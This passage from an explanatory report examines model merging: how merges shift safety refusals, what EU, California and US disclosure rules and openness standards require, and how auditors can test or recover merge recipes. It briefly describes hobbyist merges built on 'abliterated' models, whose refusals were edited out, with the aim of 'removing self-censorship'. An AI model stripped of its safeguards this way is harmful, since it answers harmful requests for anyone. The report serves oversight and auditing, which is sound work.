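A merged model can also lie between its parents but far from the point the coefficient suggests. In *Merge to Learn*, adding 24% of the safety vector raised the safety score from 50 to 89, nearly four fifths of the way to a perfect score. Merges can also affect unrelated skills. Adding either the safety or the coding vector alone lowered the assistant's science score by about two or three points, but adding both lowered it by nine.

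Merging a model with a small share of another sometimes improves its score on the reward it was trained for. Ramé and colleagues trained two image generators on different aesthetic reward models. When one generator made up 10% or 20% of the merge, the merged model scored higher on the other generator's reward than that generator did alone.

Whether a merged model falls between its parents can also depend on whether one examines its answers or its internals. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with versions specialized in mathematics and in coding, using five methods for each pair. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the merged models mostly scored between their parents or below both.

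The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read grammatical information from the models' internal activity. By this measure, many merged models contained more information about word forms and sentence structure than either parent did. For these grammatical features, the classifier scores correlated only weakly (0.14 to 0.33) with scores based on the models' answers, so the two measures rank the merged models differently.

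The study covers about a dozen models from one family, looks only at their last layer, and concerns grammar rather than values. But some safety methods, such as those for detecting deception, also rely on reading a model's internal activity. A classifier that works on both parent models may not work as well on the merged model, so a developer would need to retest it after merging.

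## Whether disclosure rules and openness standards cover merging

No EU, California or US federal law explicitly requires developers to disclose a merge. The EU has the broadest requirement, under which developers must document their training techniques, but only regulators see that documentation. Voluntary standards go further, and one of them, Hugging Face's metadata, includes a label for merges.

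### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Article 53 calls for three documents, each for different readers.

| Document | Who sees it | Covers training methods? | Required for open-source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, in general terms | Only those with systemic risk |
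| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | No | Only those with systemic risk |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | No | Yes |

The Act calls the risks of the most capable models "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, have until August 2027 to comply.

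The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 53 and both annexes unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks all changes up to 27 July 2026, shows none.

### A general phrase that probably covers merging

The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires a description of the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques, the key design choices including the rationale". On an ordinary reading, averaging models is a training technique. It is almost certainly also a key design choice when a developer builds two deliberately different experts and averages them, as the Accio Team did for Occamy-1.0.

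Other merges are easier to leave out. A developer might regard averaging the last few checkpoints of one run as a detail, like the choice of learning rate. The annex also requires information only as appropriate to a model's size and risk profile. So a developer could probably comply without mentioning a minor merge, but would find it harder to defend omitting a major one. The text does not require developers to disclose the merge coefficients or the candidates they rejected.

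For models with systemic risk, another part of Annex XI covers "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". A merge during post-training fits that phrase well, though again the annex does not mention merging.

Most developers will meet these duties through the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form has one field for "the main steps or stages involved in the training process" (recommended length 400 words) and another for how and why the developer made its key design choices (200 words). The sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict text and is then post-trained on human preferences. A developer who followed this example closely could describe Llama 3's post-training as SFT followed by DPO, repeated six times, without mentioning the averaging.

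Both fields are for regulators only. The AI Office must also state a purpose for each request and may ask only for the items it strictly needs, so perhaps no one outside the company will ever read a correct description of a merge.

The Code also has limited force. Signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance, but under the 2026 amendment it does not create a presumption of compliance. The same amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU. Adding a question about merging to the form would therefore affect signatories, but other developers could show compliance in other ways.

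### Parent models that nobody has released

The form also has a "model dependencies" field, which is shared with both regulators and companies that build on the model. If a model results from modifying "one or more general-purpose AI models previously placed on the market", the developer must name them. Someone who averaged two models downloaded from Hugging Face would presumably have to list both.

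But the parents in a developer's own merge are usually internal checkpoints that were never on the market. For Occamy-1.0, the entry would name the public Qwen model it started from, not the two experts. For Llama 3, which Meta trained from scratch, the correct entry would be "N/A".

Annex XII gives those companies little other information. According to the text on the legal website Springlex, the part about how the developer made the model covers the tools needed to integrate it, its input and output formats, and its training data. Article 53 also requires enough information for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If a merge made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the developer might have to report that weakness but would not have to report its cause.

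People who merge other companies' models will often have no duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Averaging two downloaded models uses almost no compute.

### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models do not have to produce the documents in Annexes XI and XII unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the weights under a free licence and publish information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that information about use means at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. This minimum does not include how the developer trained the model.

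A small company could therefore release a merged model under an open licence, meet every condition for the exemption and never mention the merge. The exemption is likely to matter for many known merged models, because their weights are public and several are small. Whether it applies depends on the licence and on whether the developer charges for the model. Llama 3.1's largest version would not qualify in any case, because its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

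### The public summary is about data

Every provider, including providers of open-source models, must publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires information on data from all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The template has no field for merging, so a developer can complete it without mentioning a merge.

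The template might still reveal something about a merge. If a developer fine-tuned one parent on medical conversations and another on computer code, both datasets influenced the released model and seem to belong in the summary, though the notice does not discuss this case. Even if both appear, a reader would not learn that they shaped separate models, or what share each model received in the merge. The Commission does not require the exact mix of data sources even for ordinary training. For text, the developer only has to state whether the data contains less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

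A merged model can also influence a later one by generating its training data, as may have happened with Llama 3. The template partly covers this by requiring developers to provide information about any of their own unreleased models that they used to generate training data, including, where needed, a general description of what those models were trained on. It does not require them to disclose that such a model was made by averaging.

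The Commission deliberately left training methods out of the template. It writes that it designed the template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". A developer who wants to disclose a merge can still use the boxes for additional comments.

### Where the Commission names merging

The Commission's guidelines mention "model weight merging or model weight averaging" only in an annex on how to count training compute. If a developer makes a model by combining weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the model's total.

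This can decide whether a model falls into the stricter class. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the developer then trained four experts from it, using 6 × 10²³ operations each. A single expert has a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold of 10²⁵. If the base model counts once, an average of all four has a total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above it. (Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a real case this close would be uncertain.)

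The rule could bring a merge to a regulator's attention, because the Commission expects developers to document the assumptions behind their estimates. But the total alone doesn't show that a merge took place. The count also leaves out failed experiments that yielded only lessons, and it leaves out reward models, so averaging reward models, as Meta did, would not add to it.

The guidelines are not binding, and this counting rule does not require developers to disclose merges. But the guidelines do show that the Commission knew about merging when it described what developers must count, and could describe the practice in a few words.

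### California and the US Congress

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report with each new model. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the largest Llama 3.1 model does not reach. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

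Training methods are not on the list, so a developer can comply without mentioning a merge. A merge could trigger a new report if it produced a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the developer would not have to explain how it modified the model. A separate law, California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training datasets but does not cover how they combine models.

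Congress has not enacted a comparable duty. The bill closest to this subject, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, was introduced in the House of Representatives in December 2023 and lapsed when that Congress ended. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to set standards for publishing information about "training data and algorithms". Whether "algorithms" covered merging would have depended on those standards.

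### Openness standards and the Hugging Face label

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its *Open Source AI Definition* in 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the complete code used to train the system, including a full specification of "how the training was done". This general wording covers merging without naming it, and it is stricter than the EU's because a developer can leave a minor choice out of a general description more easily than out of a complete specification. Code that stopped at the parent models would not produce the released model. The definition also gives checkpoints from key intermediate stages as an example of the parameters a developer might release, but it does not specifically require the release of a merge's parent models.

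The *Model Openness Framework* (White and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires open weights and documents such as a technical report and a model card. The middle one adds the training code, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The framework does not list a merge recipe as a separate item, so a developer could probably qualify for the lowest class without disclosing a merge. Qualifying for the highest would mean releasing most of what is needed to find it.

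The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford researchers and their colleagues first published in 2023, would by contrast cover some merges. One of its original indicators is whether the developer discloses every stage of model development, defined as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. Another is whether the developer discloses each stage's learning objective or the nature of the change. A merge that noticeably altered a model would count as a stage under this definition, even though it involves no training. But a developer that left it out would lose at most a point or two out of 100, and only if the scorers knew about the merge.

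Hugging Face is the one case where merging has its own label. A model card there can include one field for the base model and another for how the new model relates to it. The four options for that relationship are merge, fine-tune, adapter and quantized (compressed) version. Someone who merges several public models can list all of them, and the site then links the merged model to them.

The fields are optional, and they work best for hobbyists and researchers who merge public models. A company that merges internal checkpoints has no public parent models to link to. The fields also have no place for merge coefficients, although the mergekit tool writes its settings to a file that users can upload with the model.

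### Should disclosure rules name merging?

The main argument for general wording is that techniques change faster than laws. For example, Qwen2's optimizer blended in an earlier task vector at every training step, so a rule about "combining two or more trained models" might not apply to it. A longer definition could cover such optimizers but might also include routine smoothing of the weights during training. General phrases such as "training methodologies and techniques" avoid this problem and will also cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

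The other argument is commercial, since a good recipe can take many experiments to find and a competitor could copy it without paying for them. This is a reasonable objection to publishing every coefficient. It is a much weaker objection to telling a regulator, because Article 53 already places the documentation under confidentiality rules that cover trade secrets. It is also a weak objection to stating publicly that a merge took place, since Meta and Alibaba each disclosed that much in one sentence with no obvious harm.

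The reason to name merging in disclosure rules is that developers are likely to leave it out if the wording is general. A developer asked to describe "key design choices" will think first of data, architecture and training stages, and the sample answer in the EU's form encourages this. Merging is easy to forget because it takes little time and adds no data. Regulators who don't know a model was merged can't ask whether the developer compared its refusals with those of the original models.

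The two approaches are compatible. The form could keep its general wording and add about one line on merging to the sample answer. The Commission can also amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments" without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Such an amendment would be enough to inform regulators and the companies that build on a model.

A duty to tell the public about merges would probably need new legislation. The Commission can amend only those two annexes, and the public summary concerns "the content used for training", which does not include merge coefficients.

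## What a published merge recipe would show

A complete merge recipe can be very short. In August 2026, a hobbyist published a merge of two 27-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its listing, Featherless' *Qwen3.8-27B-0.9-Qwen3.6-27B-0.1* (2026), has most of the recipe in the title: 90% Qwen3.8-27B and 10% Qwen3.6-27B. The model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI also displays, has the remaining details:

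- a 40-character code for the exact version of each parent
- the number format (32-bit arithmetic, with each result then rounded to 16 bits)
- the number of tensors, or arrays of weights, that went into the merge (1,199, including the part that processes images)
- the source of the tokenizer and chat template (Qwen3.8-27B)

Many hobbyists write their recipes as configuration files for Arcee AI's *mergekit*. According to its developers, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), people have used this free tool to merge thousands of models. In its format, the 90/10 merge would look roughly like this:

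```
models:
  - model: Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B
    parameters:
      weight: 0.9
  - model: Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B
    parameters:
      weight: 0.1
merge_method: linear
dtype: bfloat16
```

Other merging rules need more fields. TIES and DARE, for example, take a density, the share of each parent's changes to keep. Mergekit generates a draft model card for every merge, so publishing a recipe takes almost no extra work.

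The parent models and their coefficients do not fully define a merge. The same hobbyist, vvsotnikov, also published *Qwen3.8-27B-test*, a plain 50/50 average of the same two versions. Another hobbyist, bigattichouse, made *QwenMix-3.7* by merging the two 50/50, but rescaled each row of weights to undo the shrinkage that averaging causes, and copied the image-processing part unchanged from Qwen3.8. "50% of each" describes both merges, but they are different models. YOYO-AI's Hugging Face card for a merge of two larger Qwen models gives no coefficients, because an optimizer adjusted the merged weights directly over hundreds of steps.

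The merge rule can greatly affect safety. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged a safety-trained model with models trained for other skills. At four billion parameters, with parents trained three times as long as the baseline, the TIES merge refused 68.5% of harmful requests and a task-vector merge refused 50%. Plain averages refused no more than 25%, regardless of training length.

### Five levels of disclosure

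The table lists five levels of disclosure. Each includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about merging | Test the released model, and look for signs of a merge in its weights | Number unknown |
| The fact that a merge took place | Ask whether anyone compared the model with its parents | Llama 3 |
| The parents' identities, the rule and the coefficients | Form hypotheses about where a trait came from | Occamy-1.0 |
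| The parents' weights | Test the parents, rebuild the merge and try other coefficients | The 90/10 Qwen merge |
| A log of rejected candidates, with the tests used to choose | Check whether the selection favoured a trait | Soofi S, in part |

Hobbyists who merge public models can reach the fourth level just by publishing an accurate recipe, since anyone can download the parents. Many uploaders disclose far less. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the 317,133 language models it studied there lacked the label that can mark a model as a merge.

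Developers have more to disclose, because the models they merge are usually internal. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) used published documents to trace by hand the datasets, models and benchmarks that contributed to 15 model families, and found 2,778 dependencies. In every family except Alpaca, an early Stanford model, some of these led back to something the documents did not name, even where the developer described the model as fully open. The paper groups merging with fine-tuning and compression as "model adaptation", so a map of this kind would show which models went into a merge, but anyone recording the coefficients would have to add them as a note.

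A log of rejected candidates is useful because selection can change a model's safety without anyone intending it. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* also tested a greedy method, which picks models by their accuracy on validation questions. The resulting four-billion-parameter merges refused at most 23% of harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the method may leave out the safety-trained model when including it lowers accuracy. The final recipe would show that the safety model was missing, but readers would need the log to see why. Droste and colleagues published part of such a log for Soofi S, listing the checkpoints and weighting schemes of the merges they tried.

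### Why parents and coefficients are not enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer describes a model as 70% parent A and 30% parent B but keeps both parents private. Outsiders test the model and find that it refuses 66% of harmful requests. At least three explanations fit:

| Parent A refuses | Parent B refuses | Weighted mean | Effect of merging beyond the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
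| 66% | 66% | 66% | None |
| 60% | 80% | 66% | None |
| 90% | 50% | 78% | −12 points |

If the parents were equally cautious, the merge made no difference. In the middle row, parent B made the model safer. In the last row, merging lowered the refusal rate to 24 points below parent A's. The recipe is the same in all three cases, and no test of the released model would tell them apart.

A recipe that omits the merge weights can still suggest what to test. In nbeerbower's *Qwen3.6-27B-TIES*, the base model's name includes "abliterated", meaning that someone edited the model's weights to remove its refusals. At least two of the five other parents have similar names. The model card lists "removing self-censorship" among the merge's aims, along with better reasoning and tool use, and describes the model as "Currently untested". A reader would reasonably expect this model to refuse very little.

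That expectation could be wrong. Another card that FriendliAI displays describes WichtelHui, an equal merge of an abliterated Qwen model and one that still refuses harmful requests. In a test of two harmful requests, the safer parent and the merged model refused both, while the abliterated parent refused neither. According to the card, this shows that refusals followed the safer parent, but two prompts are far too few to establish that, because a model that refused half of all harmful requests would still refuse both about a quarter of the time.

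### Testing a disposition across coefficients

With the parents' weights, an outsider can find out which explanation is right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rebuild the merge from the recipe and check that the weights match those of the released model.
2. Make more merges with the same rule and different coefficients.
3. Give both parents and all the merges the same prompts, and measure how often each model refuses.
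4. Compare the results with a straight line between the two parents.

If the last row of the previous table is true, the test might give the results below, which are also invented. λ is parent B's share, and the released model has λ = 0.3.

| λ | Straight line | Measured refusals | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent A) | 90% | 90% | – |
| 0.1 | 86% | 79% | −7 |
| 0.3 (released) | 78% | 66% | −12 |
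| 0.5 | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 54% | −8 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 51% | −3 |
| 1 (parent B) | 50% | 50% | – |

The released model's 66% then breaks down into 63 points from parent A (0.7 × 90), 15 from parent B (0.3 × 50) and a deviation of −12. It may be more useful to compare the released model with parent A alone, which would have refused 90% of the requests. Mixing in 30% of parent B accounts for 12 points of the 24-point drop if refusals follow the straight line, and the deviation accounts for the other 12. The other rows show the refusal rates the developer could have had instead, such as 79% with λ = 0.1.

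Some of the deviation could be chance. If a, b and m are the refusal rates of parent A, parent B and the merged model, and each model answers n prompts once, the standard error of the deviation is approximately

√{[m(1 − m) + (1 − λ)²a(1 − a) + λ²b(1 − b)] / n}.

*SLIM* (2026), a study of merging methods, measured refusals with 320 prompts from the HarmBench test and 749 from WildGuardTest. At λ = 0.3, the standard error would be 3.0 points with the smaller set and 2.0 with the larger, so a deviation of 12 points is very unlikely to be chance. But the deviation of 3 points at λ = 0.9 could easily be chance, since the standard error there is 2.5 points even with 749 prompts. Bringing the 95% margin of error there down to 3 points would take about 2,000 prompts. These estimates treat the models' errors as independent. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because all the models answer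 the same prompts and their errors partly cancel.

The size of the deviation also depends on the scale. If log-odds averaged exactly, the merged model would refuse 82% of requests, and the deviation from that would be −16 points instead of −12. A tester should choose the scale before looking at the results.

Developers also often train a model further after merging it, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3 Think. The rebuilt merge then won't match the released model, so the test has to use the model as it was right after the merge. The difference between that model and the released one is a separate component that comes from the later training.

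The test would take little time or money. Bigattichouse's merge of the two Qwen models took 33.5 minutes, so the five merges in the table would take about three hours. Seven models answering 749 prompts each would produce 5,243 answers, or about 5 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer. Featherless lists a price of $12 for output from the 90/10 merge, presumably per million tokens, so the answers would cost about $63, plus the cost of a classifier to identify refusals. Renting processors for models that no company hosts would cost more, but probably still far less than a training run.

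Researchers already run sweeps like this. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* used mergekit to try nine coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen results for Gemma-3-12B, the safety score was 22 points below the straight line in an equal merge and 24 points below it when the base model made up only 10% of the merge. A tester who tried only the equal merge would have missed that most of the loss comes from that first 10%.

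Anyone could run a rough version of the test on the two Qwen models, because the 50/50 and 90/10 merges are public. Bigattichouse compared the rescaled merge with both parents, but only on one question about *The Little Prince*. Qwen3.6 used 897 tokens to answer, Qwen3.8 used 122, and the merge used 233, well below the midpoint of 510. However, one prompt is weak evidence of how the models behave in general.

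### Recovering a recipe from the weights

If the parents are available but the coefficients are not, an outsider can calculate the coefficients. With a single weight this is simple arithmetic. If parent A's weight is 2, parent B's is 4 and the merged model's is 2.6, then λ is 0.3. With billions of weights, the usual method is least squares, which picks the λ that fits all of them best:

λ = (θ − θ₁)·(θ₂ − θ₁) / ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖²,

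where θ is the merged model and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) extended this to several parents and turned it into a public tool. The tool samples weights from the same positions in every model, so it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. Models fine-tuned from the same base have almost identical weights, so a fit to the raw weights can hardly tell them apart. The tool therefore requires the coefficients to add up to 1, which in effect subtracts one model from all the others and fits only the differences. These usually point in clearly different directions, which makes the calculation stable.

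They tested the method on three merges with known ancestry:

- For NeuralPipe-7B, a SLERP merge whose coefficient changes from layer to layer, the recovered values had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones in the attention layers and 0.970 in the others.
- For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models that combines DARE and TIES, the published coefficients were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.
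- For AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from Monarch-7B alone, the tool correctly gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch-7B off the list of candidates, it gave one of the model's grandparents 44%.

The last result shows the method's main weakness. It finds the best fit among the listed models, whether or not they are the real parents. To guard against false claims, the tool confirms a merge only if a combination of models explains the weights much better than the best single candidate. It did not confirm Monarch-7B as a merge, even though it recovered the coefficients to within about 0.01.

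If both SFT parents of Olmo 3 Think are among Ai2's released checkpoints, the same calculation should give the coefficient Ai2 did not publish. The calculation would not work for Llama 3, because Meta has not released that model's parents.

Without the parent models, outsiders can find only part of a model's ancestry. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that infers which of two related models descends from the other by comparing both with a third model from the same family. The directions from a parent to two fine-tuned versions are nearly unrelated, because each version learned something different. The directions from one fine-tuned version to the parent and to the other version are roughly the same. The model from which the directions are less alike is therefore probably the parent. On 176 language models from 16 families, the test was right 95.3% of the time,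 compared with 74.4% for the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024).

Li and colleagues also tested merges of two models with a common ancestor. The test correctly identified the merge as the descendant in 96% to 97% of cases, but it does not identify which two models were merged.

Other methods need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model's answers resemble those of a possible parent more closely than those of unrelated models. When Li and colleagues tested this method on their own collection of models, it found 146 of 160 true descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for several ancestors at once. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, its method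 found both 96% of the time. But the test cases were chains of successive modifications, in which one ancestor descends from the other, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters.

Merges are probably harder to trace, since *AttnDiff* (2026) notes that a merged model can carry a mixture of its parents' characteristic patterns, which makes it difficult to identify every parent. These methods also need a list of candidates, so none of them could identify an internal checkpoint that the developer never released.

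### Arguments against publishing recipes

For the most part, users need to know how the finished model behaves, and the best way to find out is to test it directly. Dangerous medical advice is equally dangerous whether a dataset or a merge coefficient caused it. When the budget is limited, testing the released model should come first.

Testers can't try everything, and knowing the parent models helps them decide what to try. If one parent was trained on medical conversations, for example, testers have reason to include medical questions. Knowing the cause of a problem also helps a developer choose a remedy. If the merge caused it, changing the merge coefficient might fix it in an hour without further training.

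Hong and colleagues give an example of how ancestry can explain a fault, though it involves training data rather than a merge. An early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated hallucinations from Claude 3, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained the model on Claude 3's output. Testing could reveal the hallucinations, but explaining them required knowing where the data came from.

Another argument against publishing a recipe is that it is a trade secret. The coefficients are nearly worthless without the parents, because a competitor who learns that a company averaged two internal models equally still has to train two such models. The log of rejected candidates is more valuable, because it would save a competitor from repeating the failed experiments. A developer who objects to publishing the log could instead run the coefficient test internally and publish only the refusal rates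 of the parents and the merged model. Outsiders would have to trust the figures, but they would know much more than they now do about any of the developers' merges covered here.

The argument against releasing the parents' weights is stronger. A parent trained only for coding or tool use may have lost many of its refusals, and the developer may have merged it with a safer model for that reason. Publishing the parent would give everyone the less safe version. The added risk is small if a similar model without refusals is already public, as is often true of hobbyists' merges. It could be serious if the parent is more capable than any public model.

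A compromise is to give the parents only to auditors. They could run the test on the developer's computers and publish the results without taking any weights away. The developer would keep the parents private, and the coefficients too if it preferred. But other researchers could not repeat the test or try a different one.

Auditors would also need to know that they had received the actual parent models. Rebuilding the merge can't prove this, because many different pairs of models have the same average. A developer could even hand over two copies of the released model, which would pass the check and show no effect of merging. To prevent this, the developer could calculate a hash of every checkpoint as soon as training produces it, and deposit the list with the auditor. A hash is a short code that changes if any weight changes. The version codes in vvsotnikov's recipe already serve this purpose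 for public models.
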